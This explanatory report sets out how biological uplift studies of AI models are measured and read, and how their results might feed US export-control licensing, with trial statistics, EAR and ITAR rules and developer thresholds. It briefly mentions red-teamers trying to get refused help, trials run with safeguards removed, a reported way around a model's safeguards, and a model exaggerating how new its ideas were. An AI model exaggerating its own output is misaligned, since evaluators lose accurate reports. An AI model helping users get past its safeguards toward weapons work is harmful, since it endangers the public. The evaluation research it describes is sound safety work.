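# From biological uplift evaluations to export-control decisions on AI models

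## How uplift is measured and how an export control works

Biological uplift is how much better a person or group performs a biological task with an AI system than they, or similar people, perform it without one. AI developers and governments measure it because the skills needed to make a vaccine overlap with those needed to make a biological weapon. An export control is a rule under which a government decides whether an item may go to a given person or country. The United States has used export controls for more than thirty years to try to limit the spread of biological weapons, mostly by controlling pathogens, toxins, equipment and know-how.

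Uplift testing became relevant to export controls when AI models became good at biology. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced models showed biological expertise that frequently exceeded that of human experts. No published US rule decides who abroad may have a model by testing whether it helps people do dangerous biology, even though such a test might seem the obvious basis for the decision. Much of the reason lies in how uplift tests and export controls work.

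### A trial with two groups

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model helps beginners carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that requires some of the same skills as a dangerous one. The developer recruits 100 biology students who have never tried the procedure and randomly assigns 50 to each of two groups. Everyone gets the same lab equipment, the same week to work and ordinary internet search, but only one group gets the model. Judges who do not know which students had the model then mark each attempt as a success or a failure.

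In the group with the model, 20 of 50 students succeed, a rate of 40%. In the group without it, 10 of 50 succeed, a rate of 20%. Uplift can then take two forms:

- as a difference, 40% − 20% = 20 percentage points;
- as a ratio, 40% ÷ 20% = 2.

Anyone writing a rule about uplift has to specify whether it uses the ratio of the success rates or the difference between them. If 40% of people succeed with the model and 20% succeed without it, the ratio is 2 and the difference is 20 percentage points. If the rates were 2% and 1%, it would still be true that "the model doubles success", but the model would produce only one extra success per hundred people. If they were 90% and 70%, the difference would still be 20 points, but the ratio would drop to about 1.3.

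Chance also makes the result uncertain. With 50 people in each group, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5 to 37.5 points for the difference and about 1.04 to 3.8 for the ratio. The trial is fair evidence that the model helps but gives a poor estimate of how much. A regulator who had set a threshold of 15 points could not tell from this trial whether the model exceeds it.

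The result also depends on who takes part, what the comparison group can use, and whether the model's filters are on. If the trial were repeated with experienced researchers, perhaps 45 of 50 would succeed with the model and 44 of 50 without it, an uplift of 2 percentage points. If the comparison group had last year's model as well as internet search, the measured uplift would probably shrink, because the baseline would be higher. Removing the filters that block dangerous requests may increase the uplift on a task they would have blocked. In all these cases, the model weights (the numbers learned in training, which together with the architecture make up a working model) can stay the same.

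Most biological testing of AI models is looser than this. The wider term, capability evaluation, covers any test of what an AI system can do, or help a user do, under stated conditions. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the usual mix of short-answer questions on relevant knowledge, long tasks the model does on its own, harmless stand-ins for dangerous projects, and long conversations in which specialists try to get help the model should refuse to give. Testers also record how easily a user can get around the safeguards. Without a comparison group, such a test shows what the model can produce, but one can only infer from it how much more a person could do with the model than without it.

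Comparing evaluations from different companies is harder still. The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess biological risks. But the research organization GovAI found in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that these providers' evaluations differ in methods, baselines and reporting formats. Most of the evidence in a licensing official's file would therefore be less tidy than the invented trial.

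### From listed item to license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. It does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). A license is government permission for a transfer that the rules would otherwise forbid.

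An American company that wants to share unpublished know-how for producing a controlled toxin with a research partner starts by checking whether the Commerce Control List covers that know-how. Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 4A004, which covers certain computers. The 4 stands for the category of computers and the A for equipment; an E in the same place would stand for technology. The EAR define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, which includes the toxin know-how. If the company had published the same information in an openly available journal, it would fall outside the EAR under the published exclusion, which covers information and software open to the public without restriction.

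Emailing controlled information to a laboratory in another country is an export, and if that laboratory forwards it to a third country, that is a reexport. A company can also export without sending anything abroad, because the rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an American who shares controlled biological information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office, which counts as an export to Canada. It would not be an export if both people were American. The same is true if the Canadian is a US permanent resident, because permanent residents count as US persons for this purpose.

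According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS long advised that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. In November 2026 BIS departed from that advice for advanced chips in data centers that serve certain foreign companies. WilmerHale doubts that ECRA clearly supports every part of the change. The treatment of remote access matters for AI models because most people use the leading ones in much the same way, by sending requests to a computer that somebody else runs.

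Whether a company needs permission to export often depends on the destination. For biological items, the Australia Group strongly influences which destinations require it. The group is an informal body of 42 countries and the European Union that harmonizes export controls on chemical and biological items. It grew out of the Iran-Iraq war, in which Iraq used chemical weapons made partly from ingredients it had bought legally. Fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in 1985 to align their export controls. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) gives five categories for the group's common lists: chemical precursors, chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The two equipment categories also cover related software and technology. Participation is voluntary, and each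 government makes its own licensing decisions. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were not members as of 2023.

Under the EAR, a company can send certain biological technologies to Australia Group countries without a license, so it may be able to share the know-how with a partner in Canada immediately. It will usually need a license to share it with a partner outside the group, unless an exception applies, such as the one for foreign government agencies that work with the United States or an allied government on biodefense.

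Whether an export needs a license also depends on the end user and what they intend to do. BIS keeps an Entity List of organizations that face special restrictions. It also has catch-all controls, which require a license because of a known end use or end user even when the item appears on no list. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, an exporter needs a license for any US-origin commodity, software or technology if it has "knowledge" that the item will contribute to developing, producing or using a biological weapon. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and an exporter who deliberately avoids learning the facts cannot use ignorance as a defense. BIS can also tell a company, in an is-informed letter, that a specific transaction now requires a license. A separate control covers what US persons do anywhere in the world to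 support such weapons, even when every item they use is foreign or freely available.

The item, transfer, destination and end user together determine whether the company needs a license. A condition that creates this requirement is called a trigger. If a trigger applies, the company applies to BIS, which can approve the application, approve it with conditions or refuse it. Bloomfield and colleagues put the wait at a month or more, although BIS can grant authorizations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named parties. An exporter who skips the process risks civil and criminal penalties.

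The State Department administers a separate, stricter system, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which covers military items and their technical data, including biological agents designed or modified for military purposes. Almost any release of that data to a foreign person needs authorization. The ITAR's exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia do not cover controlled information on biological agents. A conversation that needs no license under the EAR because the listener is Canadian may therefore need one under the ITAR if it is about a militarized agent.

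### Four conversions

Between the students at their benches and the official with an application there are four conversions, and different people usually carry them out.

1. **Study result to threshold finding.** The developer has a figure of 20 points, for one harmless procedure, among students. Its safety policy concerns something larger, say a model that could significantly help people with basic training to make a biological weapon. Somebody has to judge whether the figure supports that conclusion. A threshold finding is a developer's or government's conclusion that a model has, or may have, reached a defined level of dangerous capability. The words "may have" matter, because a cautious company can make the finding without having shown that the model crossed the line.

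2. **Finding to written criterion.** The finding concerns one model, and the people who made it had the whole test record in front of them. A rule has to cover models that nobody at the agency has seen, in terms that an exporter can apply before it ships. The drafters could write in an uplift score, describe a dangerous function, or fall back on something easier to count, such as the computing power that went into training.

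3. **Criterion to a legally recognized item and transfer.** Suppose the drafters settle on models that give beginners substantial help with specified work. They still have to say what the item is. It might be the file of weights, the software around it, a single answer that contains controlled technology, or access through a website. Each choice brings a different transfer with it. A person downloads weights, reads an answer and logs in to a service, and existing law does not treat the three alike.

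4. **Item and transfer to license decision.** An official now has an application from a named customer in a named country, perhaps a hospital that wants the model for cancer research. The trial concerned students. The official has to decide how much a result about them bears on the hospital, and whether conditions on use would deal with whatever risk is left.

Careful work later will not correct a mistake made at any of these points. For example, a precise license condition does little good if the criterion selected the wrong models.

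### Why the two halves fit badly

An uplift evaluation measures how much a model helps a particular user with a particular task, compared with a baseline. The invented trial's 20-point result is for these students, this procedure and this alternative, not for the model on its own. Export law classifies items and transfers. Advanced chips suit that system well because BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance, a measure of computing power that a seller can work out from the design. That rating is the same whether the buyer is a university or an army. The buyer's identity can affect the license but not the classification. An uplift result, by contrast, depends on who uses the model.

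Export law already takes users into account, since the catch-all controls depend on who will use an item and for what. CSET argues that these rules would already make it hard to use US-origin language models to help other countries develop weapons, and that BIS could inform a company that it needs a license to send an otherwise uncontrolled model to a worrying recipient. That seems right when somebody has specific information about a customer, but the controls do much less in the ordinary case, when nobody does. An uplift trial estimates how often people succeed if they try, whereas the catch-all trigger depends on whether a particular customer is going to try. A model could double the success rate of everyone who attempts a dangerous procedure, and its developer would still have no "knowledge" that any given subscriber intends to attempt one.

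An is-informed letter avoids part of this difficulty because BIS does not have to show what the exporter knew or find a criterion that works for every model. An official alarmed by a test result could in principle go straight from that result to a letter about one named model, skipping the second conversion. But other developers learn little from such a letter about where their own models stand.

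### The position in December 2026

The United States has no listed control on model weights. The January 2025 regulation known as the AI Diffusion Rule created an entry for them, ECCN 4E091, but BIS never enforced the regulation and formally removed the entry on November 19, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) both confirm. The new rule covers chips and data centers. In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), more effective weapons of mass destruction appear among the dangers that justify limits on computing power, yet the license requirement turns on the chips, their destination and the companies that use them, with no test of any model's biological capability. (The text speaks of "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "Artificial Intelligence",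 because an executive order changed the term.)

The US government has used export controls against named models once. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and it lifted the order on June 30. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) attributes the order to a reported way around Fable's safeguards and does not mention a biological evaluation. News coverage from October to early December 2026 shows no later US order against a model and no published rule triggered by a biological evaluation.

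On October 26, 2026, the US Treasury published a draft rule that would add biotechnology, including certain computational tools, to its restrictions on American investment abroad. The rule, described in National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*, does not cover exports. A Chinese draft of October 16, 2026 would add 40 technologies to the country's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI, and would prohibit the export of specified technology for modifying pathogens. Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the proposals treat model weights separately from the products built on them. Chinese exporters of the listed technologies have had to register before export since October 16, even though the comment period ran until November 15.

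## What biological uplift studies have found

### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct evidence on biological uplift comes from a randomized trial in a working laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, help beginners do hands-on biology. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 used the internet alone, and the other 77 people used the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off.

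The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received goals but no instructions and had to work out which materials to request. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

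The main outcome was success on all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with the models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by three quarters to the models more than doubling it.

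This result does not rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group would succeed, but far fewer people did. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

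The other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. The LLM group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The strongest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference, but leaving out dropouts weakens the protection against bias that randomization gives. The LLM group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

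Because success counts were low, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. The estimated success ratio for a typical task of this kind is 1.42. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that it exceeds 1. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

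Someone summarizing the trial for a regulator could accurately say that it found no significant effect, that the models raised success by a factor of about 1.4, or that they probably did not raise it by a factor of more than 2.6. These summaries would push a regulator in different directions. The upper bound is probably the most useful to somebody worried about dangerous models, but it applies only to mid-2025 models used by these novices. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

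### Novices at a computer

Studies done at a desk are cheaper and have a longer history. In 2024, RAND, an American research organization, and OpenAI both published studies in which people planned or researched biological tasks in writing, with and without a language model. Neither found that the models of the time gave a statistically significant advantage.

The results changed with the next generation of models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had LLMs with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of in silico (computer-based) biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. It reports that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

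The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for a ratio of success rates. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy in the internet group was about 5%, so the odds were 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%. Zhang and colleagues report "over 17%" for the LLM group. That group's accuracy was therefore about three and a half times the internet group's, or roughly 13 percentage points higher, which is still a large effect.

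The study was also only partly randomized. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds to work with or without LLMs on long coding problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions, switching between the two conditions from task to task. This lets each person serve as their own comparison, but ten people is a small sample for claims about novices in general. Some participants in the study also already had experience evaluating language models.

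One of the written tests was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025 and which has become a standard measure of a model's practical virology knowledge. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting but exclude explicitly hazardous material. Zhang and colleagues report that the leading model in the original VCT study outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialties.

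In the study, novices scored 5.1% on the VCT with the internet alone and 27.7% with LLMs. Experts without LLMs scored 22.2%. These scores look low because each question lists four to ten statements, and the person has to pick out every true one and no others. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, or about 6%, so the novices without LLMs did about as well as someone guessing on the questions that are easiest to guess. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their score does not establish the limit of what an expert can do.

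Novices with LLMs beat the internet-only group on seven of the eight problem sets. The exception was a long virology problem, on which the internet group scored 58.2% and the LLM group 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper behind the problem, and they suspect that this removed most of the advantage, because finding the right paper was part of what the models would have helped with. (They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is not clean.)

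Of the participants with LLMs, 89.6% gave no indication that the models' safeguards had caused them difficulty. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the safeguards barely slow such use. That may be right, but some participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and the figure does not show how the same people would have done with the safeguards off.

### Trials and exercises in system cards

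Developers report their own biological tests in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model and what safeguards they added. These tests resemble planning an attack more closely than academic studies usually do, but they involve fewer people.

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials of this kind showed notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. In July 2025 the institute listed no such trial for any of the six other developers it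 compared, including OpenAI.

Anthropic has continued to run uplift trials with people. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists one on a virology protocol and another on a catastrophic biology scenario. Its more recent card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes an exercise with more expert participants, parts of which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another involved rare earths. Graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

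These figures are estimates, made by graders and by people who had just used the model, of what would have happened without it. Such estimates may be unreliable. In the laboratory trial, people without LLMs became more convinced over the eight weeks that an LLM would have helped them, while people who had LLMs became less convinced that they did help. The participants in the Mythos exercise had more expertise and a much better model, and their estimates may well be right, but confirming them would require a comparison group.

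In the same exercise, no report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model exaggerated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross the company's higher biological threshold, but he objects that outsiders cannot tell what result would have counted as crossing it.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the preceding model, reaches a similar verdict. It agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about chemical and biological (CB) risk but points out that this conclusion rests heavily on subjective judgments from what may have been fewer than ten experts. It also questions one automated comparison with human scientists. It estimates that the humans had between 2 and 10 times the model's resources, in which case the test could have understated what the model can do. The review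 found no sign that anyone outside Anthropic had checked the biological evidence before release.

OpenAI's public evidence relies more on comparing its models with experts and earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level in the company's safety framework. The biosecurity organization SecureBio tested the largest, GPT-5.6 Sol, and compared its scores on knowledge questions with those of PhD-level experts. SecureBio also had the model carry out long tasks, such as writing code for a laboratory robot, and asked its own scientists to probe a version without safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that on three of four knowledge tests, Sol outperformed every model the group had tested before. None of these tests had a comparison group of users, so they do not measure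 uplift.

### Why written tests and laboratory trials diverge

In one of the two 2026 studies with novices, LLMs more than tripled accuracy, while in the other they made no detectable difference to the main outcome. This gap needs explaining because the studies used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and both compared LLM access with internet access alone.

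Some of the gap comes from reporting the results as ratios. On the VCT, novices' scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, a ratio of 5.4. In the laboratory, the success rate for growing cells rose from 55.3% to 68.8%, a ratio of 1.25. Because 55.3% of the comparison group already succeeded, that ratio could not have exceeded about 1.8, even if everyone with a model had succeeded. The gains are much closer in percentage points, at 22.6 and 13.5. The use of ratios does not explain the poor results on the harder laboratory tasks, where there was plenty of room for improvement.

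The usual explanation for those is tacit skill, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as handling samples without contaminating them or recognizing healthy cells by eye. An LLM can describe these skills, but a description may not be enough. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, which fits the idea that beginners need to watch somebody do the work. However, more than half of the novices without LLMs managed to grow cells, a task that experts had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit skill.

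A later review of the trial's records further weakens the tacit-skill explanation. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez and three colleagues at SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They focused on the DNA assembly task, which begins with choosing materials and a method, a step that can be done entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the LLM group who requested materials had requested the right ones. But many had requested several options, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones at the bench. By the new count, only 33 people used the right materials. Of those, 29 also used the right method, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

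If 56 people started with the right materials and 12 succeeded, about 21% got through the hands-on work, and lack of manual skill looks like the main obstacle. If only 29 started with a workable plan, the figure is 41%, and manual skill looks like less of an obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that wrong advice from the models explains part of the poor result, but acknowledge that nobody can know how the other participants would have done with a correct plan. The 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, in which case 41% is too high for novices in general.

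If novices were held back mainly by a lack of manual skill, better models would help them only a little, but if bad advice was the obstacle, uplift should rise as the advice improves. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That prediction seems reasonable, although it is based on a test of models rather than of people using them.

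Model age therefore matters more for how long a result stays useful than for the gap between the two studies. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026. By then developers had released newer models, and a licensing official who relied on the trial in December 2026 would be using results from models more than a year old.

Another difficulty is elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. Benchmarks usually give models precise questions in an expert's vocabulary, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognize a wrong answer. In the computer study, LLMs working alone often beat novices who were using LLMs. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2%, while novices with LLMs scored 25.3%. In the laboratory, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, and people who used the models more did no better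 at growing cells. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 models handled badly written prompts much worse than the 2026 models do. A beginner can therefore get less from a model than a benchmark suggests, and a practiced user can get more than a trial with beginners would show.

A failed experiment can also take up days, whereas a wrong answer on a written test loses only one question. Participants in the laboratory could make as many attempts as they liked within eight weeks, but they had to succeed in growing cells before they could start producing the virus. The LLM group got further through the steps but did not complete the whole sequence more often than the internet group. A longer trial might have let more of the LLM group finish, or it might equally have let the internet group catch up.

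Laboratory work is also messier than most written questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) makes this point and introduces a test of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. Many existing benchmarks use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images that scientists deal with every day. Such a test should narrow the gap between written and laboratory results, but it still evaluates the model rather than a person using it.

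Both studies are limited by their internet-only comparison. Hong and colleagues blocked every AI tool they knew of for the comparison group, including the AI summaries in search engines. This was the right way to measure what LLMs as a whole add, but it provides little evidence of what one more LLM adds for someone who already has several. An export official considering a particular model needs to know the latter, since a foreign customer who is refused that model will presumably use another one. The closest evidence in these studies comes from the long virology problem, where giving everyone a better starting point seems to have removed the advantage.

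### What "uplift" means for biological AI models

Everything so far concerns language models that people talk to. Biological AI models, also called biological design tools, are trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences, and they predict or design biological molecules. A beginner can't use a protein model as a guide through laboratory work. *Global Risk Index*, a RAND Europe presentation (Zakaria, 2026), accordingly describes these tools as posing a different kind of threat from language models.

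Researchers usually assess AI-enabled biological tools without human participants, by judging how useful what a tool can produce or predict would be to someone trying to cause harm. The broadest attempt is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in 2025. It identified more than 1,000 such tools and matched several dozen of the most advanced to the steps of developing a biological weapon. RAND's follow-up, *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, gives tools that design proteins or predict how viruses mutate as examples of what malicious actors could misuse.

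In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examined ESM3, a protein model whose smallest version anyone can download. They considered seven standard steps in an attack, from intention through design and testing to release, and concluded that ESM3 could plausibly make four of them easier. They call these judgments subjective and sort them into broad categories such as "likely" and "realistic possibility" to avoid implying false precision.

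Whether help with four steps matters depends on the other three. Suppose an attacker has some independent chance of getting through each step, and the model raises that chance by a tenth at four of them. The overall chance of success rises by a factor of 1.1⁴, or about 1.46. Qureshi and colleagues rely on an argument by Sandberg and Nelson that small improvements at several steps can combine in this way into a large relative change. But if the attacker has almost no chance at one of the remaining steps, the overall chance stays close to zero even after this increase. Peppin and colleagues argued in 2025 that today's biological tools are unlikely to increase real-world risk. Scores for individual steps cannot settle this disagreement, because nobody has measured how likely people are to get through the steps with or without the tool.

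A RAND method from February 2026 tries to account for the user's skill. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Biological Design* (2026), it scores changes to five functions of a virus, such as the range of hosts it can infect, by the severity of the consequences and the technical skill the actor would need. If better AI lowers the skill required, the method counts that as uplift. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "uplift", but it is still an expert's estimate of what people could do.

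The likely users also differ, because ESM3 is most useful to people who already know a good deal of biology. A trial with philosophy students would probably find that it helps them very little, but that result would not show that it gives a trained team little help. This difference in users may not last. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that a language model without working safeguards could supply much of the missing knowledge, and SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol already include tasks in which the model designs proteins with biological AI tools. An assessment of either kind of model alone would miss what a user could do with both.

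### What each design could tell a regulator

None of these studies was designed with a licensing decision in mind, and they bear on different parts of one.

| Design | What it measures | Legal question it could inform | Legal question it could not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized laboratory trial with novices | Change in hands-on success when beginners have a set of models as well as the internet | Whether access by unskilled users is a serious enough concern to justify a control | How to classify a newer model, or what access adds for a skilled team |
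| Computer-based study with novices | Change in the accuracy of written answers and code | Whether a model makes specialist knowledge usable by people without training | Whether those people could carry out the work in a laboratory |
| Knowledge test such as the VCT | A model's score compared with experts or other models | Whether a model meets a written criterion based on a fixed test | How much the model helps any particular user |
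| Planning trial or expert exercise in a system card | Quality of plans, or estimated time saved, for a few people using one named model | Whether that model deserves closer review, or a letter to its developer | Where to set a threshold that other developers can apply to their own models |
| Scoring of a biological AI model's functions | Expert judgment of which steps toward harm the model could make easier | Which functions a control-list entry might describe | Whether the model raises anyone's actual chance of success |

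## From a study result to a threshold finding

Turning a study result into a finding that a model has, or may have, a dangerous capability requires choosing a decision rule. The rule specifies how much uplift counts and how sure the decision-maker must be that the model provides it. Two careful people who accept the same data can reach opposite findings if they choose different rules.

### Several findings from one estimate

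For example, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues produced a pooled success ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. An official might want to know how likely it is that the models raised success by half, or doubled it.

The interval is enough to calculate a rough answer. The calculation below, which does not come from Hong and colleagues, treats the uncertainty about the ratio as lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve.

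1. The natural logarithms of 0.74 and 2.62 are −0.301 and 0.963, and their midpoint is 0.331.
2. A 95% interval covers about 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 1.264 ÷ 3.92, or about 0.32.
3. The logarithm of 2 is 0.693, which is (0.693 − 0.331) ÷ 0.32, or about 1.1, standard deviations above the midpoint. About 13% of the curve lies beyond that point, so the chance that the models more than doubled success is about 13%.

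The same steps give about 41% for a ratio above 1.5 and about 85% for a ratio above 1. The 85% is close to the 85.5% that Hong and colleagues calculated, so the approximation looks adequate, though it may be less accurate for large ratios.

Hong and colleagues also estimated an effect of 1.32 on completing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The table applies four possible rules to both estimates.

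| Decision rule | Typical task | All three core tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift above 1 is more likely than not | 85%, met | 78%, met |
| Uplift above 1.5 is more likely than not | 41%, not met | 30%, not met |
| A doubling has at least a 10% chance | 13%, met | 7%, not met |
| A doubling cannot be ruled out at 5% | 13%, met | 7%, met |

All of these findings are accurate. Under the 10% rule, the finding also depends on which of the two estimates an official picks, although both come from the same participants and statistical model.

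The definition of success matters too. After the trial, but before they knew who was in which group, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure, because they had supplied participants with so little material. The correction was sensible, but an official bound by a criterion in a published regulation could not have made it so easily.

An Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), deliberately applied several rules to one set of data. In the study, 527 people with limited scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks in set scenarios. Some had only internet search, some had an unreleased model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with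 the model on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which writers had used the model.

Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, covered at least 10% of the scoring range, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. The biology results did not meet this criterion, but they exceeded the thresholds for two others. Experts judged the instruction in 19% of the biology plans written with the model to be at expert level (the threshold was 10%), and 96% of the plans involved technical instructions from the model (the threshold was 70%). The results also fell short on a fourth criterion, how likely the plans were to work.

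Gupta and colleagues count a model as providing uplift only if its results meet every criterion, and only the radiological results did. If meeting one criterion had been enough, the results for all four kinds of weapon would have qualified.

The criteria met in biology are the weaker ones. Software classed a conversation as instructional if a response contained one keyword from each of two lists, which much ordinary science help would also do. The expert-level rating describes what people produced with the model, but doesn't compare it with the work of people who lacked the model. The material-uplift rule does make that comparison, but it is strict enough that a real, modest improvement could fail it. Also, nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement in the revised plans may come from a second day's work. That flaw would exaggerate the model's contribution, so it gives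 no reason to doubt the negative result in biology.

### The developers' thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a framework that sets levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the principle behind its framework as an if-then commitment, under which the company introduces stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level.

OpenAI uses two levels, and the press report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes their April 2025 wording. A "High" model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a "Critical" one could "introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". In biology, the difference is roughly between making a known kind of weapon easier to obtain and making a new kind possible. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced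 the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, oversees this process.

Anthropic also has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July 8, defines CB-1 as covering models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (for example, an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and to deploy them. CB-2 covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new weapons, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists.

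Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), a model reaches the CBRN level if it gives actors with low to medium resources uplift "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". A lower "tracked" level covers a material risk of attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. Google also sets alert thresholds meant to flag a model before it reaches the critical level.

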